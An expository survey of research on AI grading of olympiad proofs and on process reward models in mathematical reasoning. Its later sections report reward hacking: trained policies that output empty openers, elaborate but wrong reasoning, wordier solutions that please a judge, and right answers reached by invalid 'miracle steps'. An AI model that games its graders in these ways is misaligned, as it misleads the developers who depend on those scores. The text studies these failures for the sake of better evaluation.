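Olympiads usually grade proofs from 0 to 7. A 7 means a complete proof, a 6 usually means a complete proof with a small flaw, and lower grades reward partial progress. Graders follow a marking scheme for each problem, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root.

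| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

A solution with a flawed last step can get at most 5 points, and one that stops after the second step at most 3. Merely stating theorems earns nothing, which should stop a grader from giving credit for the right vocabulary. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes for this study, and experts who reviewed early versions complained that many did give points for stating a lemma or formula without proving it. The experts considered this the most important fault to fix, and they judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable.

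Studies of proof grading often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa for grades that have an order:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

QWK weights each disagreement by the square of the difference in points, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. "By chance" means that both graders give each grade as often as before, but to proofs chosen at random. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) warn in *RefGrader* that QWK can be low despite high agreement when most proofs get the same grade. Suppose two graders each give a 7 to one proof in 100 and a 0 to the rest, but choose different proofs. They agree on 98 of the 100, yet their QWK is about zero, the level expected by chance.

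### Deciding whether a proof is correct

AI judges do best when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 people who had competed at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded 5,062 proofs written by six models as correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues had AI judges grade 292 of these proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when its verdict was the majority of five attempts. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

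Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. The study doesn't report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs separately, but if all of GPT-5's errors were wrong acceptances, it would have accepted about 17% of the wrong proofs. That upper limit is far below the false-positive rates of many judges that reply without reasoning, but it is still about one wrong proof in six.

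Models have more trouble judging their own proofs. Three of the four judges that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate on their own proofs, and o3 judged only 77% of its own correctly. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but graded o3's proofs almost without bias. A model probably misses its own mistakes for the same reason it made them.

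### Too much credit for weak proofs

Grading partial progress is harder than telling complete proofs from incomplete ones. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade solutions to 2025 olympiad problems from MathArena, a site that publishes models' solutions with human grades. The grader saw only the problem and the solution. It separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it gave too many points to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4, and almost never gave fewer than 3. Its grade was within one point of the human grade for 32% of the solutions. Always guessing the most common grade would have been within one point for 56%.

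Giving the grader a reference solution raised its QWK only from 0.36 to 0.42. A longer procedure that also wrote a marking scheme raised it much more, to 0.73 in the best version. The model sorted several reference solutions by approach, chose the group closest to the solution it was grading, broke that approach into main steps and divided the 7 points among them. It then looked for errors, including contradictions with the reference, before awarding any points. Results were similar on a second set of 90 problems.

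Ma and colleagues also found that the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did. They collected 435 proofs by three models, had experts grade them, and tested o3 as a grader when given different materials.

| What o3 saw besides the problem and proof | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 points | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
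| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without the materials, o3 was lenient and also worse at telling good proofs from poor ones. It gave poor proofs 1.7 points more, and good proofs 0.8 points less, than it did when it had both materials. The marking scheme helps partly because the human graders used the same one. When the team generated new schemes for the same problems, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20 points.

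Reference solutions help much less when a judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. GPT-5's accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus was 89.3% without one and 89.0% with one, and no judge gained more than five points. A capable judge can often detect that a proof fails without having a correct proof to compare it with, but it needs one to assess how much progress the attempt made.

Polished writing seems to contribute to the excess credit. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which o3's grades with and without the materials differed most, and 80% of them had a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental error. Without the materials, o3 described one proof, from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, as "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With them, it identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave 1 point. The team did not count how many of the other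 proofs were as polished, so polish may be no more common among these 20 than among the rest.

The same study offers some support for the view that judges err because they don't solve the problem. On problems where o3's own proofs had scored 2 or less, o3 gave 1.4 points too many when it graded without materials. But the other models probably also wrote poor proofs for these hard problems, and o3 overrated poor proofs in general, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

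### Errors that remain with full materials

The best grader in that study, ProofGrader, takes the median of five grades by o3, which is given both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its grade was more than one point too high for 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low for 12.2%. It grades some wrong proofs too high because they look complete, but it isn't lenient overall.

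Ma and colleagues inspected 50 of ProofGrader's failures. They call one kind "appearance-of-completeness", in which a solution has the sections, lemmas and conclusion that the marking scheme leads a grader to expect, but its central claim is false. In one example, o3 carried out several correct manipulations and then rewrote a key condition wrongly, so that a whole range of values seemed to satisfy it. In other cases, ProofGrader treated a false claim as a true one that only lacked justification. It also gave high grades to elaborate constructions without checking the conditions they depend on.

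Such errors could do more harm in best-of-N selection. In a test of this, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human graders gave the proofs that ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs. When o3 could only mark each proof as correct or incorrect, its choices averaged 2.48, because it could not rank proofs with the same mark. ProofGrader's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, so convincing wrong proofs did not come to dominate its choices at this scale. However, none of the proofs came from a model trained to score well with the grader.

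### Planted errors in orderly proofs

A stricter test breaks a correct proof while leaving the rest of the text orderly. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this by hand in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, using the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They planted errors in the reference solutions, such as logical gaps and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and obtained 48 solutions that deserved different grades. Two experts graded all 48, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.76.

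None of the 20 models in the study reached 0.70, an acceptable level under guidance on automated scoring in education. The best score was 0.69 with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and 0.53 without them. The table shows results for some of the models, based on the average of 16 grades for each solution. Bias is the model's grade minus the experts' grade.

| Model | QWK with materials | Bias with materials | QWK without | Bias without |
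|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 0.29 | +2.08 | 0.06 | −2.83 |
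| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

The models were biased in different directions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict in both settings and Gemini 3 Pro too generous in both, while DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted by almost five points depending on what it was shown. The study used only 48 solutions, so small differences between models mean little. It also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

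The materials made every model in the table except Gemini 3 Pro more generous, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found. GPT-5's bias fell from +1.03 to +0.30 with the materials in their study, but rose from −0.63 to +0.98 here. The proofs are a likelier explanation than the wording of the grading prompt, and the wording is probably not the reason, since Ospanov and colleagues got much the same results when they tried ProofGrader's prompt on four models. Models wrote the proofs in Ma and colleagues' study from scratch, so a wrong proof often departed visibly from the marking scheme. A reference solution with a planted error still follows the scheme almost line by line.

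Another result supports this. Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode off, reached a QWK of 0.80 on the earlier proofs but only 0.36 on proofs with planted errors. The two sets differ in their spread of grades, which affects QWK, but the gap is very large. Good results on ordinary model-written proofs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge will grade a wrong proof that closely resembles the right one.

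### A wrong proof that went from 2 points to 7

One of the 48 solutions is a geometry proof that the experts gave 2 points. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, graded it 16 times in each setting. Without the materials, its grades averaged 1.94, and in a typical response it listed four faults. For example, the proof treats two parallel lines as perpendicular, and it relies on a four-sided figure being a rectangle when in general it isn't.

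When Kimi-K2.5 had the marking scheme and the reference solution, it gave the same proof 7 points all 16 times. One item in the scheme gives credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of the circle through three others. The model gave this credit on the grounds that the proof shows this, although without the scheme it had found the steps leading to that claim missing or false. The model received both materials together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the marking scheme alone would have had this effect.

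Ospanov and colleagues say smaller models accept wrong proofs because they rely on pattern matching. Each item in a marking scheme describes part of the correct proof, so a wrong proof that uses the same theorems in the same order will contain the terms the item mentions. Grading one item at a time also hides how errors spread. If the first step defines the wrong object, a later step that uses it is worthless but may look correct by itself. Asking how many of 3 points a step has earned may also bias the grade towards 3.

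The paper says that larger models avoid giving credit to steps that depend on an earlier error, because they take the error into account when grading those steps. But one of its own examples shows Gemini 3 Pro making this mistake. The problem is about dividing cupcakes around a circle, and the experts gave the solution 0 because its initial definition was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro took off points for the definition, then gave full credit to two later steps that depended on it. Its grades for the solution averaged 5.25. So the mistake isn't limited to small models, though these are selected examples and don't show how often it occurs.

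The judges had a correct solution in front of them, so their failure to solve the problem can't fully explain these cases. The cases fit better with the view that judges credit the look of reasoning, if "look" includes the choice and order of theorems as well as layout and tone.

Repeating the grading didn't help Gemini 3 Pro, which gave the same grade all 16 times for 38 of the 48 solutions. It graded better when it wrote the best case it could for every grade from 0 to 7 and a separate prompt then scored how strong each case was. Its QWK rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and its bias fell from +1.4 to +0.3. On the cupcake problem, the model's case for a 0 was that a valid theorem applied to a wrongly defined object earns no points, and the procedure chose that grade. The model could evidently recognize the fault when prompted to argue for a low grade. But part of the gain may come from strictness,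 because ties went to the lower grade, and in one published example that rule alone produced the right answer.

### Correct work that graders mark down

A judge that rewards the expected signs of reasoning is also likely to penalize correct work that lacks them. ProofGrader made some errors of this kind. When a solution to a USAMO problem had a valid approach but mislabelled a point, the grader treated every later relation between angles and lines as unproved. It also required justification for trivial steps that human graders would let pass. One of Son and colleagues' judges likewise underrated many of the experts' solutions, which were correct but often terse.

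ProofGrader also gave some undeserved low grades for other reasons. Some solutions begin with a failed attempt and then restart with a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but ProofGrader sometimes counted errors from the failed attempt and gave almost no points. It also sometimes deducted points twice for the same mistake, by withholding the points for a step and then applying a general deduction.

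AI judges grade real students' work less accurately than model-written work. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 student answers from high-school exams, on topics such as sequences and derivatives, and 224 model-written answers to the same problems. The judges saw a reference solution with points for each step. The table gives the share of answers they misgraded by two points or more.

| Judge | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
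|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

When a second person regraded 50 of the students' answers, no grade differed from the original by two points or more. The scoring rules were therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

The judges seem to have erred mostly by grading too generously, not by marking students down for untidy or abbreviated work. The researchers reviewed 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the dispute was over how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit that the student had not earned. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual format, and the researchers don't report how many of those grades were too low.

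Presentation also explains little of the gap. The researchers rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a standard format while keeping their logic, and Gemini 3 Pro was still off by two points or more on 64 of them. Some of the other eight might have received more accurate grades on a second grading even without the rewrite. The students' mistakes may be less familiar to a language model. A small model used as a probe was much worse at predicting the students' faulty steps than those in model-written answers.

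Graders therefore sometimes mark terse or unusual proofs too low, but these studies document more thoroughly that graders give weak proofs too much credit. In training, both errors would push a policy towards longer and more conventional proofs, whether or not those proofs are correct more often.

### What formal checking settles

A formal proof assistant such as Lean avoids these problems for the part of the work that it checks. The author writes the statement and the proof in a precise language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Headings, confident wording and the names of famous theorems do not affect the result. A proof with a missing step fails however complete it looks, so the false-positive rate for a given formal statement is effectively zero.

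Formal checking doesn't replace every kind of grading. A proof with a sound idea can fail the check because it was translated badly into formal language, and the check doesn't measure partial progress. In 2025, Ma and colleagues described automatic translation of ordinary proofs as brittle. That year, Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proof writing on Putnam problems. The best formal model they tested solved under 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a subset. Formal provers have been improving quickly, and a more elaborate private system had already reached 50%.

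A successful check also doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement it is given. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A statement that uses this subtraction by accident may be much easier to prove than the original problem, or may be a different claim altogether. A translator can also add an assumption that no object satisfies, from which any conclusion follows.

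Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. If an AI judge does this, it could accept a wrong statement because the right terms appear in the right order, as Kimi-K2.5 did with the geometry proof. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can realistically check it.

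## Whether rewarding each reasoning step makes models reason better or only sound better

An outcome reward gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward should favour solutions with sound steps. But few steps can be checked mechanically, so the scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM). If the PRM gives high scores to steps that only sound right, training will produce more of them.

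### How a process reward model is built

To build a PRM, developers split written solutions into steps, usually at line breaks, and obtain a label for each step. They then train a language model to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from there.

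The best-known correctness labels come from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 of them for 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4. Labellers marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and positive if it was acceptable and moved the solution forward. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Later steps build on a mistake, so it is unclear what "correct" means for them.

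Value labels require problems with known answers but no human labellers. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. This is a noisy measure of whether a step is correct, because the model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

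Developers compare whole solutions by combining the step scores, often by taking the lowest score or the last one. Suppose a shirt costs $40, the shop takes off 25%, and a 10% tax applies to the reduced price. The correct total is $33, but the solution below taxes the original price and gets $34. The scores are invented.

| Step | PRM for correctness | PRM for value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The discount is 25% of $40, which is $10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
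| 2. The reduced price is $30 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 3. The tax is 10% of $40, which is $4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4. The total is $30 + $4 = $34 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| **Minimum** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Last value** | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The PRM for correctness catches the error under the minimum rule but misses it under the last-value rule, because the addition in step 4 is correct. The PRM for value catches it under both rules. However, applying the minimum rule to value scores would underrate a correct solution to a hard problem. Its scores might be 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99, starting low only because few attempts at the problem succeed. The minimum rule would give the solution 0.10, and the last-value rule would give it 0.99.

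In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when PRMs chose among eight solutions. Judging each solution by the score of its last step worked best for PRMs trained on estimated chances of success, while using the lowest step score or the product of all step scores worked better for those trained on labels from people or an AI judge.

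A policy can also exploit each rule in an obvious way. A convincing ending can make up for any earlier mistakes under the last-value rule, and the safest solution under the minimum rule is one that makes no claim that could be wrong.

### The original case for rewarding steps

The first evidence for process rewards came from DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. People then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version for reasoning errors. In every row of the table, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model decided which to use.

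| Training | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

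The first two versions got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on answers more often reached them through faulty steps. In one of its solutions, a man who changes his face mask on every outing "goes out 6 face masks every day", but the final number is correct.

Step labels had little advantage over answer labels, though. The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet it reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the PRM. Its scores agreed with human step labels more often than with the answer labels it had learned from (85% against 77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps can more easily lead to good results. The error rates are also rough, since the 3.5% could be from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether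 both raters or only one had to see a mistake.

Training the policy on PRM scores reduced wrong answers in this study. At each step, the policy generated 96 candidates, the PRM selected one, and the policy learned to imitate the finished solutions. When it then generated a single solution per problem without the PRM, its share of wrong answers fell from 41.1% to 34.4%, about the same as with a reward for right answers (35.0%). But the table shows no sign that this training reduced reasoning errors. With the PRM selecting, the reasoning error rate was 3.5% before training and 3.8% after.

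Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a stronger case for PRMs, but only for selecting solutions. Their PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. On 234 recent questions from school science exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions each, the PRM picked a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also trained smaller ones on identical solutions labelled by the large PRM. The models trained on step labels still clearly outperformed those trained on outcome labels.

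The study did not train a policy on the PRM's scores. When it used the scores to select solutions, counting neutral steps as good instead of bad changed the results by less than a point. The choice could matter far more in training, because a policy can add any number of neutral steps. Something similar happened early in the labelling, when each solution continued from a step that a labeller had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

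The PRM also missed some mistakes that had nothing to do with style. In one problem, two people exchange coloured balls, and the PRM accepted a solution that counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour when there are ten. A grader would probably have to do the counting itself to notice the error. The view that judges err because they fail to solve the problem predicts this kind of miss.

### What ProcessBench and the Qwen lessons changed

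Checking whether a process reward model (PRM) chooses solutions with right answers tests its judgment of the steps only indirectly, because it could do well by recognizing right answers and ignoring the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgment directly. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics training marked the first mistake, if any, in 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models. Even with reference solutions to consult, the experts could not agree on about 30% of the models' solutions, which the team discarded.

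Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a mistake was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems. On the hardest set, an outcome reward would therefore have given full credit to about half of the right answers despite faulty reasoning. This is a reason to check steps and to doubt value labels, which count a step as good whenever it leads to the right answer.

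Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, compared three sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The table shows how often each resulting PRM chose a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it found the first mistake in solutions from ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

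| Source of the labels | Solutions | Right answers chosen | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' labels) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Ranking the process reward models (PRMs) by how well they found mistakes gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by how often they chose the right answer. The PRM trained with human labels found mistakes best, using less than a third as many solutions, but chose slightly fewer right answers than the others. A simple majority vote chose the right answer 66.2% of the time, more often than any of the PRMs. Developers who judged PRMs only by their choice of answers would therefore have picked the one that was worst at checking steps.

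Zhang and colleagues conclude that many process reward models (PRMs), which are meant to score each reasoning step, have drifted towards grading the answer. They tested PRMs on solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, and none of the PRMs from other developers caught more than 28% of the flaws on average. Four of these PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

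To address this, they kept only the solutions where the estimated chances of success and an AI judge pointed to the same step as the first mistake, about 40% of the data. The Qwen PRMs built this way scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench and caught 54% and 58% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found the 7-billion-parameter Qwen family's results the best overall in its own comparison, which it credits to the extra step labels.

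OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, did better still, scoring 87.9 with only a prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompted model can reason before it judges a step, whereas an ordinary PRM returns its score immediately. Newer methods try to combine the two approaches. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a model to reason about a solution's steps by rewarding it for correctly predicting whether the solution succeeds.

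### Whether step scores follow the logic

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models judge a solution in relation to its question. In one experiment, a PRM chose the best of eight solutions by a small Llama model on four mathematics benchmarks. The chosen solutions were right 33.0% of the time when the PRM was given the question and 31.1% when it wasn't. When it was given a question from a different problem, the figure fell to 23.2%, slightly below the 24.8% for a single unselected solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a text is consistent, not whether the solution answers the question.

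The result is less serious than it sounds. A written solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it uses, so removing the question may remove little information. The PRM also clearly used the question when it had one, because giving it the wrong question hurt its performance. Still, a preference for consistency makes a PRM worse at catching the errors that Zhou, Xu and colleagues found in strong generators, which tend to miss something early and then reason consistently.

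In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) came closer to making the two kinds of edit that a clean test needs. They had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions, then measured how much the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the minimum rule for Qwen's PRM, which looks for the first error, and the last-value rule for Skywork's, which estimates the chance of success.

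| Edit | Qwen PRM, average change | Skywork PRM, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording barely changed either PRM's scores, which counts against the view that judges reward the appearance of reasoning. Corrupting the logic lowered the scores, but by how much varied widely with the PRM and the corruption.

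It is unclear what each PRM misses because the paper's text and averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes swapped questions, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly misses them. But in the averages, Qwen's PRM penalizes them more. The text also says that Qwen's PRM left many solutions with an added assumption near their old score, which is hard to reconcile with an average drop of 0.78. Both the text and the averages show that detection is uneven.

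Tiwari and colleagues call PRMs "fluency detectors", but these edits don't support that description. GPT-4o wrote all of the new wording, so every version was presumably fluent, leaving no difference in fluency for PRMs to detect. Some of the corruptions may also have been harmless. In their example, the corruption adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which might not affect the rest of the argument.

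### Training on step scores alone

For the stronger evidence in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2024 AIME problems, with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

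To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

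The 57% might not reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing keeps the order of the steps, the choice of theorems and much of the detail, which can all make a wrong solution look rigorous. The 43% is also approximate, because the published comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing lowers the scores of those solutions too, less of the drop is due to training. The correction is probably small, since rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 with Skywork's larger PRM.

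The contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 may be the study's most useful result, because it suggests that a PRM can seem unaffected by style on ordinary solutions and still reward stylistic features that a policy finds in training. A test on a fixed set of solutions would miss this. But the two figures come from PRMs of different sizes and from different problems, so the comparison should be repeated with a single PRM.

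The policy trained with Qwen's PRM failed in another way. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Similar empty openers fool some judges, but here the PRM did its task, which was to find the first error, because the sentence contains none. Under the minimum rule, leaving out the answer doesn't lower a solution's score. The mistake was using a score for avoiding errors to measure whether the policy solved problems.

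Training with Skywork's PRM, by contrast, produced elaborate but wrong reasoning, which is much closer to what the first view predicts. However, both failures occurred under conditions that favour reward hacking. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly solve any of the problems, so nearly any rise in reward had to come from wrong solutions. There was also no outcome reward to penalize a wrong or missing answer. The experiment shows that these PRMs can be exploited, but not what happens when a policy can also raise its score by solving problems correctly.

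### Policies that can solve the problems

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that a policy with a better chance of success can learn from a PRM alone. They trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it on three Qwen policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The way training turned step scores into credit mattered most. Reinforcement learning ordinarily credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gave later steps no credit.

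Suppose the four steps of the shirt solution score 0.9, 0.9, −0.7 and 0.6, where wrong steps score below zero. Ignoring discounts for later steps and the comparison with other solutions, the credit is as follows.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 3 (the error) | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives a solution's opening steps a large reward even when the solution is wrong. The sum also grows with every extra step that the process reward model (PRM) scores highly. In the experiments, policies trained on the sum learned to write introductory thoughts without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately. Policies trained on the minimum step reward became about as accurate as policies trained on checked answers, in roughly 30% as many updates.

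So a process reward used alone can improve real accuracy. But the minimum is not a complete fix, since Tiwari and colleagues' policy collapsed with a PRM that used it. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies shorten their solutions to one step or none, and had to change how training compares solutions to prevent the one-step solutions.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues also trained several policies on PRM scores in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). With a PRM trained on human labels, policies tended to start reward hacking quickly. The team also trained a PRM without any labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step when it considers several solutions together. Policies exploited this PRM less often and less severely, and one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ended up 4 points more accurate than when it was rewarded for right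 answers. Both PRMs learned from the same solutions, so the labels seem to matter, but it is unclear why human labels would make a PRM easier to exploit.

The length of training may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy trained only on a judge's rubric scores for its reasoning improved normally for 300 updates, reaching 44.0% accuracy, so a study that stopped there would have reported a success. Its solutions then grew much longer, because the judge scored wordier ones higher, while accuracy stopped improving. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates as the reward reached its maximum. Uesato and colleagues trained for only five rounds and kept the one with the fewest wrong answers, so their good result does not show that longer training would have been safe.

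This policy could solve many of its problems before the collapse, so problems that were too hard for it can't fully explain reward hacking. Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received both kinds of reward, but late in training it kept gathering evidence and often stopped without producing a final result.

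Selecting among finished solutions exploits the weaknesses of a process reward model (PRM) much less than training does, because the policy can't adapt to them. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs have a clearer advantage in selection than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

Even where training on step scores raises accuracy, the reasoning may not have improved as much, because solutions that reach the right answer to a hard problem often contain a flawed step. To measure the improvement, people would have to check the steps of solutions with right answers from before and after training, without a PRM selecting which ones they see. Uesato and colleagues came close, but their PRM selected the solutions that people checked, so its effect on the policy's own reasoning remains unknown.

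## Attempts to tie step rewards to correctness

Training on step scores alone can reward steps that look good but don't lead to a correct result. Several teams have therefore combined process and outcome rewards, counting the step score only when the result matches a known answer or passes a set of tests. For tasks without such a check, others have tried detailed rubrics and judges that reason before they score.

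### Right answers reached by invalid steps

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking only the final answer can't distinguish a rigorous derivation from a guess with an invented derivation attached. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning from a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcome rewards. In some solutions, the mistake did not affect the answer. For example, the model might find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. In others, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears without justification after confused working.

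Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. An outcome reward would reinforce such recall as much as real reasoning.

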